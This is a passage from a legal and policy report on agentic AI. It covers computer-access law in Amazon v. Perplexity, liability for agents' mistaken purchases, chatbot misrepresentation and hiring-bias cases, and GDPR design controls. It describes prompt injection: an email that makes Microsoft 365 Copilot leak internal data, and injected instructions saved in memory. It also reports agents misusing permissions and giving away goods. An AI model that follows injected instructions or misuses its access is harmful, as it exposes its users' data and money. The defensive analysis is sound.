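On 18 August, Amazon asked for a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the case, arguing that the original three had applied the wrong standard in reviewing the injunction (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The usual deadline for asking the Supreme Court to take the case is 90 days later, on 9 December.

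The lawsuit continues in the district court. The appeal concerned only a temporary order, so the judges decided what Amazon was likely to prove on the evidence so far. More evidence about how much Perplexity controls the Assistant could still change the outcome.

### Which facts could reverse the result

The court limited its holding to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon.com. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the court expressly declined to decide whether a developer could itself be accessing a website if the facts, or the developer's degree of control, were different. The table applies the Ninth Circuit's reasoning to some other designs.

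| Design of the agent | What contacts the website | Likely position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| It works in the user's browser on her request, as Comet does | The user's computer | The user accesses the site, and the developer does not |
| It only reads pages that the user has opened | The user's computer | A stronger case for the developer than Comet's |
| It works in a browser on the developer's servers | The developer's computers | Undecided, but closer to *Power Ventures* |
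| It works on the user's computer, but the developer decides which sites to visit and why | The user's computer | Undecided; depends on the developer's control |
| It reads only public pages | Either | Probably no violation, because public pages need no authorisation |

The third row covers a common design in which the developer runs the agent's browser on its own machines, so that a task can continue after the user closes her laptop. Even if her request were the same as in Comet's case, the developer's computers would be contacting Amazon's, and her permission might again have no legal effect after a letter from Amazon. WSGR Data Advisor advises developers to avoid such direct connections. It is odd for the effect of a user's permission to depend on where the browser runs, which she may not know and which makes little difference to the shop.

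Greater autonomy could also weaken the developer's defence. The judges noted that the Assistant relies on the user's direction as well as on Perplexity's instructions. That description fits a request for one kettle fairly well. It fits less well when a user told an agent months ago to "look after my travel from now on" and the agent logs in to an airline's website unprompted because it predicts that fares will rise.

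The last row comes from *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit held that the idea of access "without authorization" does not apply to public websites. EFF relied on this because anyone can view most of Amazon's product pages without an account. The argument was weaker against this injunction, which covered only the protected areas.

### Claims the court left open

The court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether Amazon had lost $5,000, or whether Perplexity could be liable in contract or tort. It added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

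In *hiQ*, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles won its CFAA appeal, but the lower court then found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against the company and a permanent ban.

Amazon's position is harder because its obvious contract is with the customer, who wanted the purchase made. To hold Perplexity liable over Amazon's terms, it might have to prove that Perplexity had accepted them itself or had wrongfully induced customers to break them. Amazon could also claim trespass to chattels, a tort that covers interference with property such as a server, but it would normally have to show some harm to the system. It might also be able to sue under the federal law against circumventing technical protections for copyrighted material.

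In comments he added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman mentions a precedent that may help Amazon. In 2007, Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software ticket brokers used to buy up scarce tickets. As Goldman understands it, the brokers ran the software themselves, with some continuing help from RMG. He suggests that courts may now have to examine how much a developer does for its users, which could lead to inconsistent rulings and expensive litigation.

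### User choice against control of the site

EFF's best argument is that Amazon's reading of the CFAA, under which ignoring an owner's stated preference is enough for computer crime, would let any website forbid password managers or the screen readers that blind people use. Companies have tried to use the CFAA against price comparison tools for more than twenty years. Amazon also has a commercial interest in what shoppers see. In its appeal, Perplexity accused Amazon of wanting to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

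Research would suffer too. EFF cites a study that used automated browsers to send booking requests on Airbnb and found that hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. Such work sometimes needs more than public pages, and in *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that journalists and researchers often depend on volunteers who give them access to their own accounts.

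Amazon's best argument is about security and customer data. In its October 2025 letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories but disclaimed responsibility for keeping them safe. EFF's description answers the complaint about passwords, but not the one about shopping histories. A shop may also have good reason to treat an agent differently from a person. A product review can contain a prompt injection, and an agent that reads it while logged in to an account with a stored card could do real damage.

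The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported Amazon's request for a rehearing. It argued that the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). It also said that the judges had ignored evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant. This is a fair criticism of the fourth step, because a company that works out how an agent should navigate an online shop has more influence over what happens there than the maker of an ordinary browser.

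EFF has the better case on the CFAA, because a criminal law against hacking is a poor way to decide who may compare prices. Amazon's concerns justify narrower rules on security and data. They also make it reasonable for Amazon to expect to be told when it is dealing with an agent.

### Must an agent identify itself?

The Ninth Circuit did not rule on whether hiding the agent was wrongful, because it found that Perplexity had not accessed the website. The ruling therefore does not require developers to announce their agents to websites, but developers have no general right to disguise them. A website's terms can require identification, and a false identity might support a claim in contract or tort. The EU AI Act's transparency duty does not apply here, because it protects people who deal directly with an AI system, and the agent is dealing with a web server.

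Even an honest user-agent string would be weak evidence of which software is visiting a website, because any program can send any text. Chrome's string has long included the names "Mozilla" and "Safari" so that older websites will work with it. Reliable identification requires some form of cryptographic proof.

The larger difficulty is that a shop can block every agent except its own once agents identify themselves. Identification also lets the shop guard against prompt injection or limit how fast an agent makes requests. Developers will have little reason to identify their agents unless something restricts such blocking, so a duty to identify would probably work better together with limits on discrimination against agents. Congress could write both into one law. Senator Mark Warner has proposed the AI AGENT Act, a federal framework for consumer-facing agents whose full title refers to "Nondiscriminatory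 Transfer", according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Where this leaves the user

The judges were anxious to protect users from prosecution. But if the user is the one who accesses Amazon, she could also be the one liable if that access is unlawful. Goldman raises this problem in his comments, asking whether Amazon could now bring computer-crime or other claims against Perplexity's customers.

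An ordinary shopper is probably safe under the CFAA, because she has her own account and password and so is authorised to enter. In *Van Buren*, a police officer took money to search a licence-plate database, against his department's rules. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a shopper who uses a forbidden tool with her own account breaks the site's rules but does not access it without authorisation. Her position would be weaker if Amazon had closed her account or told her personally to stay away, because under *Power Ventures* an express refusal ends permission.

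Contract is the more realistic risk. Amazon would gain little by suing a customer over a kettle, but it could suspend her account, which may matter more to her than damages. (Whether she has to pay for a kettle she did not want is a separate question.)

The user would be answering for choices that Perplexity made. The company decided which user-agent string Comet sends, and its servers guide the Assistant through the shop. Few users will look at that string or know that a website's terms may require it to be accurate. An employer is better placed to check the terms, because it can read a booking site's terms before adding the site to its travel agent's approved list. For private users, the developer could check the terms once for everybody, but it has less reason to now that the ruling has made the CFAA claim against it unlikely to succeed.

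## Who bears the loss when an agent acts wrongly?

Suppose an employee has to fly to Lyon on 12 March, but the travel-booking agent in the Spanish regulator's example buys a non-refundable €400 ticket for 21 March. Nobody checks the ticket until the night before the trip, when the employee has to buy another. The €400 loss could fall on the user, the organisation that deployed the agent, the developer or the company that handled the payment.

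Privacy law does not settle who bears the loss. A controller must protect data whether or not anybody loses money, and breaking this duty can lead to a fine, which goes to the state, whereas liability law concerns compensation for the person harmed. The two overlap in Article 82 of the GDPR, which lets people claim for financial loss or distress caused by an infringement. The controller must pay unless it proves it was in no way responsible, but a processor pays only if it broke its own duties or ignored the controller's instructions. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a claimant must show actual damage as well as an infringement. An employee whose agent told five booking sites about her disability might have such a claim. If the agent booked the wrong date, she or her employer would have to rely on contract, payment or tort law.

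### The user and the contract

The airline will want to keep the money, because it has sold a seat and is ready to provide it. Its claim to the money depends on whether software can bind the person it acts for.

In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model text that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's commentary *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action, so the term covers simple ordering software as well as LLM-based agents. Under section 14, which the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000) sets out in the standard wording, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. The official comments treat the software as a tool, so if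 a company programs its computer to order goods when stock runs low, the order is the company's own. The drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might let such programs act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition.

The ticket therefore probably binds the employer, or the traveller herself if the trip is private. However, section 10 of UETA has a rule on errors. The think tank commentary *From Chatbot to Checkout*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, reads it as letting people avoid a purchase if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) similarly describes it as a way for customers to reverse a shopping agent's transactions.

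Section 10(2) protects only an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent, such as a traveller who types 21 instead of 12 into an airline's booking form. If the traveller's own agent enters the wrong date, a court would first have to treat the agent's error as hers. She would then have to show that the airline's site gave no chance to correct it, although most sites display the date before payment. It may not matter that only the agent saw the date. The rule fits better when the seller runs the agent, because the customer then makes her mistake while dealing with the seller's software.

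Other errors fall under the ordinary law of mistake. A US court will usually release the mistaken party only if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The airline sells many tickets for 21 March, so it has no reason to suspect that this one was bought by mistake.

These rules are harder to apply when both sides use software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), programs on a cryptocurrency exchange traded ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate after a technical failure. Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the trades. Because the programs did only what they were programmed to do, the majority considered what the relevant programmer had known, and found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake. When a language model books a flight to Lyon, a court has less to examine because no programmer decided anything about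 that flight.

The UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on this problem in July 2024, but it binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree in advance to whom an automated system's actions are attributed. Otherwise, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to carry them out, even if the result was unexpected. The guide published with the law (UNCITRAL, 2025) lists factors for identifying that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need not know what steps the software took. The guide treats liability as a separate question, so a traveller who is bound by a ticket that an agent bought may still have a claim against the agent's supplier.

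Article 8, an optional provision, prevents the other party from relying on an action if, first, the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and, second, the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. A ticket for the wrong date fails the second condition. The case for relief is clearer in an experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, in which an agent running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A customer who persuaded a shop's agent to do this would find it hard to claim that she thought the owner expected it.

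Businesses that trade through agents can set their own rules on agents' errors in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for this, though the European Law Institute has not yet adopted them.

For an ordinary traveller, cancellation rules may matter more than any of this. Airlines selling flights to or from the United States must generally let customers who book directly at least seven days before departure either cancel within 24 hours for a full refund or hold the fare for 24 hours without paying. The EU's 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases covers goods such as a kettle, but not passenger transport or hotel rooms for fixed dates.

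### The payment provider

If the airline refuses a refund, the traveller may ask her bank for one. Banks and card companies generally have to refund unauthorised payments, but the tests vary:

| | US credit card | US debit card or electronic transfer | EU payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Truth in Lending Act | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E | Second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) |
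| When a payment is unauthorised | Somebody without actual, implied or apparent authority made it, and the cardholder did not benefit | Somebody without actual authority made it, and the consumer did not benefit | The payer did not consent to it in the form agreed with her bank |
| The customer's usual maximum loss | $50 | $50 or $500, depending on how soon she reports a lost card; more if she ignores her statement for 60 days | €50, unless she was fraudulent or grossly negligent |

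All these tests concern permission to pay. A traveller who gave the agent her card and told it to book a flight has permitted the payment, even though the flight is on the wrong date. A card dispute over undelivered goods would probably fail too, because the airline will provide the flight that was booked, to Lyon on the 21st.

Now suppose she had told the agent to spend no more than €200. *Martin v. American Express* (1978) is an unfavorable precedent for her. A man lent his credit card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500, but the associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the $50 limit on the cardholder's liability did not apply, because he had handed over the card voluntarily. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer is likewise liable when a relative or co-worker exceeds her permission, until she tells her bank that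 this person may no longer make transfers.

Those rules refer to a "person", and an agent is not a person. A court might treat the developer as the person to whom she gave the card, or it might treat the agent as her tool and find that she made the payment herself, but she would not get her money back under either reading.

PSD2 offers somewhat more protection against overspending. For most online payments, the bank must authenticate the customer in a way tied to the exact amount and recipient. She might receive a request on her phone to approve €400 for the airline, which would alert her that the agent had exceeded her limit but not that it had chosen the wrong date, because the request does not show when she is flying. Once she approves the payment, she can hardly argue that she did not consent to it. EU negotiators provisionally agreed on replacement rules in November 2025, but PSD2 still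 applies.

Her case is better if a prompt injection made the agent pay a fake hotel, because she never meant to pay that recipient and gave the criminal no authority. The bank could reply that she had authorised the software that made the payment, and it is unsettled which argument would win. Evidence may decide many of these disputes. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* notes that a company may know its agent followed a sensible path but be unable to prove that the user authorised the specific outcome.

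An employer has weaker rights than a private traveller because Regulation E covers only consumer accounts, and PSD2 lets banks and business customers agree to set aside several of its protections.

### The deployer

An organisation can also be liable for what its software tells customers. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

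In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it answered that passengers could apply for them after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

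The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that reasonable reliance on the statement caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part less than another.

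Moffatt won C$650.88, the difference between the price paid and the price with bereavement fares. Interest of C$36.14 and fees of C$125 brought the total to C$812.02. (The tribunal's own figures contain two slips in addition, which seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

People often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for more than it decided. Hedley (2024), in a note to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The tribunal did not rule on whether a disclaimer could have protected Air Canada, because the airline never submitted the contract terms it relied on. Nor did the tribunal consider how accurate a careful company's chatbot has to be. It found carelessness largely because two parts of the website contradicted each other, which comes close to making a company liable for any false answer. But the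 tribunal was right to reject the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and UNCITRAL likewise regards automated systems as tools without legal personality.

*Moffatt* would help the traveller if the airline's own software had told her the Lyon ticket was refundable, but not if her agent had misread a correct page, because then the airline would have made no false statement.

A booking platform that supplies the agent is more exposed to liability. Under the EU's Package Travel Directive, a trader that has agreed to arrange a package is liable for errors during the booking, unless the traveller or extraordinary circumstances caused them. The directive could cover a private trip for which the platform's agent combines a flight and a hotel. It would not cover a flight alone, or business travel under a general agreement with an employer. An employer that runs its own travel-booking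 agent is both deployer and buyer, so the airline keeps its €400. The employer would have little justification for charging the employee, who did not make the mistake.

California has turned the main point of *Moffatt* into a statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, signed in October 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026.

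The California law creates no liability of its own, so the claimant still has to prove every part of her case. Defendants can also present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer that may not plead that its agent chose the date independently may still plead that nobody could have foreseen the error, which could revive part of the old defence. That argument would not be convincing for a wrong date, since developers know that language models sometimes confuse figures.

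### What the developer's contract allows

The employer may try to recover the €400 from the company that supplied the agent, but the contract will probably limit the claim. Software suppliers commonly provide their products "as is", make customers responsible for checking the results, and cap their own liability at a small sum or at the fees paid over a set period. With a cap of 12 months' fees, a customer who pays €15 a month could recover at most €180. Some contracts also require the customer to compensate the supplier if a third party sues the supplier.

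Whether such terms are valid depends partly on who the customer is. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a US court might find it unconscionable to place all responsibility on users, and that a contract cannot remove the UETA right to correct errors. But US courts seldom find a liability cap unconscionable when the customer is a business. In the UK, a cap in a supplier's standard terms with another business must be reasonable, and a cap of one year's fees may well meet that test.

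EU consumers are better protected. A standard contract term does not bind them if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to their detriment. The Digital Content Directive also requires a digital service to match its description and perform as a consumer can reasonably expect, and suppliers cannot exclude this by contract. A travel agent that often books the wrong day would fail that test, though one that did so once in 10,000 trips might pass. Under the directive, the consumer can have the service corrected, get a lower price or end the contract. Compensation for the wasted ticket depends on national law.

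Suppliers can reasonably argue for some limit on their liability, because a service that costs €15 a month cannot insure every purchase its customers make. That argument is much weaker when a supplier has advertised its product as able to shop unsupervised but excludes all liability for unsupervised purchases.

A negligence claim against the developer may also fail because courts in the United States and England generally do not award compensation for carelessness that causes only financial loss. One exception covers false statements on which the claimant relied. Canadian law has a similar exception, and Moffatt's claim fell within it. These exceptions may not cover an agent that silently buys the wrong ticket, because it has made no obvious statement.

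### Defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of carelessness. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs on a supplier's servers. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, whether software counted as a product was disputed. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability the product has to learn or acquire new features after release.

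The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes. It also covers the loss or corruption of data, unless the data is used professionally. If an agent tidies a laptop and deletes ten years of family photographs, the owner may have a claim. She has no claim for the Lyon ticket, because the directive excludes purely financial loss. Its preamble adds that privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

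For harm that does qualify, the directive allows a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and to presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court may also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The model company may be liable as the maker of a component, alongside the company that built the agent. Neither can exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

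The European Commission had planned a second law for cases outside product liability. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. It would also have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. If an agent wrongly rejects someone for a job or a loan, that person must therefore rely on the GDPR, discrimination law or national rules on fault.

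The United States has no single rule on whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed. Even where software counts as a product, tort law often bars claims for financial loss alone.

### Can a vendor be the employer's agent?

US discrimination law may allow an injured person to hold a developer liable without having a contract with it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and was rejected for all of them. In February 2023, he sued Workday but none of the employers. The main federal discrimination statutes cover employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of a person or company that acts for another. *Algorithm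 as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains Mobley's theory that employers made Workday their agent by delegating part of their hiring to it.

Judge Rita Lin accepted this theory as a basis for the suit in July 2024. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but allowed the claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she relied on the number of rejections and their timing, since some arrived outside business hours and within an hour of the application. In her view, the complaint described software that took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than merely applying employers' criteria "in a rote way".

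An agent in law is subject to the control of the party it acts for. This is a difficulty for the theory because employers cannot inspect how Workday's software scores people. Chang replies that a right of control is enough, even if the employer rarely exercises it. Employers can switch features off, overrule a recommendation or end the contract. This is a good answer to the claim that Workday is too independent to be an agent, but the same powers also support Workday's main defence that the employers made the decisions.

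In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) gave preliminary approval for applicants over forty to join a nationwide group action against Workday for age discrimination, though Workday could later ask the court to break up the group. HR Dive reports that in January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants against disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts have held. The suit continued, and Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports a later ruling that claims under California law can also proceed because Workday has its headquarters there.

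More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse class actions on race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday contends there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these applicants. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated or that Workday was in fact the employers' agent.

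If Mobley wins, employers will still be liable for their own discrimination, but applicants will have a second company to sue. *Amazon v. Perplexity*, in which the court treated an agent as its user's tool, offers developers limited reassurance because it concerned access to a computer. A developer whose software ranks people may have a part in the decision itself, even if someone else runs the software.

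### Fault, strict liability or a division of the loss

Liability for negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care, so it gives developers a reason to test their models and does not punish them for errors that nobody could have prevented. It works badly for small losses. To prove that a developer trained or tested its model carelessly, the employer would need internal records and an expert, who would cost far more than €400.

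Under strict liability, the claimant need only prove the error and the loss, not that anyone was careless. The argument for holding developers strictly liable is that they can correct a fault for every customer at once and spread the cost of the remaining errors through their prices. But developers do not control which tools a deployer connects or how clearly a user writes her instructions. Many disappointing results are also not clearly errors. A ticket for the wrong day is clearly an error, but a hotel two kilometres further from the meeting may be a sensible way to save money. If developers had to pay for every disappointing result, they would probably make their agents ask for approval so often that the agents saved little work.

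A court could instead divide the loss. Perhaps the employee wrote "the 12th" without naming a month, the employer had switched off approval for purchases, and the model misread the calendar. Dividing the loss by fault is fair in principle, and California's new law leaves room for it, but someone has to reconstruct what each party did. Gardhouse and colleagues call this kind of fragmented responsibility a "many hands" problem, and the practical danger is that each company blames the next until the customer gives up.

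No single rule suits every loss. For injuries and destroyed property, the EU's approach is reasonable, because the victim can claim from any liable manufacturer and the companies can then divide the cost among themselves. Hiring and lending decisions need rules on discrimination, since the main dispute is whether the decision was wrong.

For routine purchases, the cap on customers' liability for unauthorised card payments is a better model than a lawsuit, because it gives banks a reason to prevent fraud without requiring customers to prove that the bank was careless. A similar rule could require the supplier to refund, up to a fixed sum, any purchase that departed from a clear instruction, unless the buyer had approved a screen showing the error. The supplier would have to keep a record of the instruction and the screen, and would lose the dispute if it could not produce them. Some customers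 would blame the agent after changing their minds, but the record would usually show that they had. Neither the EU nor the United States has such a rule, so the employer will probably have to bear the €400 loss unless its contract with the supplier says otherwise.

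## Which controls can developers build in, and do they work?

Liability rules apply once something has gone wrong, but privacy law also requires organisations to prevent mistakes. Under Article 25 of the GDPR, a controller must build the data protection principles into the design of its systems. Under Article 32, controllers and processors must keep personal data secure. The GDPR mostly lets them choose the techniques. An agent's developer can tell the model how to behave, or put ordinary software between the model and its tools to block forbidden actions. Such software is generally more reliable than instructions, but it can only enforce rules that somebody has written down.

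### Prompt injection and the duty to keep data secure

A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider exploits this weakness by placing text that looks like an instruction in a web page, document or email, and an agent that reads the text may follow it. The user may not have to do anything. The AEPD describes attacks that begin as soon as an agent processes an incoming message. Because the agent acts with its user's permissions, one message can affect every service the user has connected to it.

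In June 2025, the security company Aim Security published details of such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and files. Its researchers showed that an email from a stranger could make Copilot leak internal information to an outsider without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the available technology and its cost. It does not require a complete defence against prompt injection, which nobody has. But an employer that connects an agent to every mailbox would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, because a regulator has described it in a public guide.

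If personal data leaks, the controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. A processor, such as the agent's supplier, must inform the controller without undue delay. Every US state also has a breach notification law, but these laws typically cover only listed types of data, such as Social Security numbers, so a leaked itinerary might not be covered.

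The GDPR's definition of a breach includes accidental disclosure, so an agent that emails a passport number to the wrong client has caused one. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, tells controllers to assume failures will happen and plan for them. By its count, organisations in Spain sent people more than 200 million breach notifications in 2025, or about four per inhabitant. Leaks by agents may be harder to notice than most, because a search query containing a passport number looks like ordinary traffic.

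### The Rule of 2

As a minimum standard, the AEPD recommends the "Rule of 2". It began in 2021 as a security rule for web browsers, and several authors, including some at Meta, have since adapted it to agents. It concerns three properties that an agent may have:

- it processes input that nobody has checked, such as incoming email or web pages;
- it has access to sensitive information;
- it acts automatically, with effects inside or outside the organisation.

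An agent may have any two of these but not all three. An outsider's message could direct an agent with all three to find sensitive data and send it out, and removing any one of them blocks a step in that process. As an example of a forbidden design, the agency describes an agent that receives any email, has unrestricted access to its user's sensitive information and sends replies by itself.

The travel agent has all three properties too. It reads hotel websites and calendar invitations from clients, it holds a passport number and a payment card, and it buys tickets. The employer would have to give something up:

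| What the employer gives up | How the travel agent changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | It prepares the searches, messages and bookings, and the employee approves each one | Several interruptions per trip, and she may stop reading the requests |
| Unchecked input | It reads only fixed fields, such as prices and dates, from ten vetted booking services, and ignores invitations from outside | No guest reviews or unlisted hotels, and it misses trips that a client proposes |
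| Sensitive data | It searches the open web with only a city and dates | It cannot detect the trip or pay, so the employee does both |

Requiring approval only for the final payment would not be enough, because the agent's searches also send information out of the organisation. For ordinary business travel, blocking unchecked input is probably the least disruptive option, since most employers already have preferred suppliers.

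A developer could also split the agent in two. One part would receive only the city and dates, search the open web, and return a hotel's identifier and price in fixed fields. The other would hold the passport and card numbers but read nothing from the web. Each part would then have only two of the properties. The split fails if the parts can exchange free text, because an outsider's instruction could pass from one to the other.

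The AEPD presents the rule as a starting point that deals only with cybersecurity. An agent can follow it and still share too much, since agents that disclosed private facts in tests often did so with no attacker involved.

### Permissions that fit the task

The agency's basic principle for permissions is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs. This helps with data minimisation as well as security, because an agent cannot read a mailbox it has no access to. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that permissions should shrink or end when the task does. For the Lyon trip, the agent might have a single-use card number with a €400 limit and read-only access to one employee's travel entries, both expiring after the booking.

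According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has the same access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them. Suppliers advise customers to switch tools on only when necessary, which leaves customers to enforce least privilege (limiting access to what the task needs) by hand.

Telling a model which tools it may use is not enough. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) found that models given a list of permitted tools and a direct ban on the rest did not reliably obey. The researchers then added a proxy, a program that sits between the model and its tools. The tools were connected through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard. The proxy compares the agent's attributes with each tool's requirements, removes forbidden tools from the list the model receives, and checks every call again before passing it on. Unauthorised calls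 fell to 0%, and the proxy added little delay in a test on a single machine.

A result of zero is expected because the proxy blocks forbidden calls whatever the model writes. The guarantee assumes that the service issuing agents' identity tokens is trustworthy and that nobody has tampered with the register of tools. It does not cover misuse of permitted tools. For example, the travel agent needs a mail tool to send the itinerary, but could also use it to send the passport number to a stranger. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) found in preliminary tests that models still misuse the permissions they have, especially under prompt injection.

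Writing the policy is harder than enforcing it. *Systems Security Foundations* describes this as an unsolved problem with two possible approaches: software could infer a policy from the user's request, or an administrator could write one. Software that infers the policy may misunderstand the request in the same way the agent does. An administrator cannot foresee every task, but could realistically write a policy for an agent that only books travel.

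### Filtering data before a tool call

A permitted tool call can still contain more personal data than the task needs. Filtering out the excess supports data minimisation and, where health data is involved, helps the controller comply with the prohibition in Article 9. The AEPD suggests checking data between the steps of a task, perhaps with a small language model that removes or flags personal details. It also recommends rigid formats for tool calls. For example, a hotel search might have fields only for the city, dates and number of guests, with no field for a diagnosis. Where a service requires a login, one-time tokens can replace the user's identity, which makes it harder to link her weather query to her hotel search.

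Developers can also filter the data before the agent sees it. Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues tested this in *AirGapAgent* (2024). Without the filter, an agent built on Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the user data it should have withheld, but only 45% after an outsider misrepresented the situation in a single message. With the filter, a separate model first selects the data the task requires, and the agent that talks to outsiders receives nothing else. This protected 97% of the data under the same attack. The filtered agent is less flexible, since it has to go back to the user if, for example, a hotel unexpectedly asks for a date of birth.

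### Separate and expiring memory

Developers can divide an agent's memory by purpose, user and case to support purpose limitation, and set expiry dates to support storage limitation. The AEPD accepts several degrees of separation, from physically separate stores to labels that the software checks when it searches. Labels are cheaper and more flexible, but a single faulty search can bypass them all.

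Memory also prolongs security failures, because an agent can save an outsider's instruction and follow it weeks later. The agency therefore suggests switching storage off for risky subtasks, checking saved entries for harmful content and deleting any stored passwords.

The travel agent could keep one folder per trip and delete it once the employee has settled her expenses. It could also keep a short list of preferences that she can edit. She might then have to repeat something she told it in January. A developer should also save the source and date with every entry, because a summary may mix facts from several trips.

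### Approval of risky actions

Some actions need a person's decision because no fixed rule can settle them. The AEPD would require approval for high-impact actions, irreversible ones such as payments and permanent deletion, and unusual behaviour such as opening a database unrelated to the task. Users could add their own limits. The list of actions needing approval should be short, because people pay little attention to constant requests. Each request should show the recipient and the exact data, because "Allow the agent to contact the hotel?" gives the employee nothing specific to check.

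According to the ICO, many agents let people watch their work live, for example as the agent navigates a website. This may help during a trial, but people who watch every booking from start to finish save little time.

Making actions reversible reduces the need for approval. The agent could buy a refundable ticket and let the employee cancel it the next day, though refundable fares usually cost more. Cancelling does not undo a disclosure. A hotel still knows that a guest uses a wheelchair after the room is cancelled, so the agent often has more reason to ask before sending data than before buying a ticket.

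### Who delegated what to which agent?

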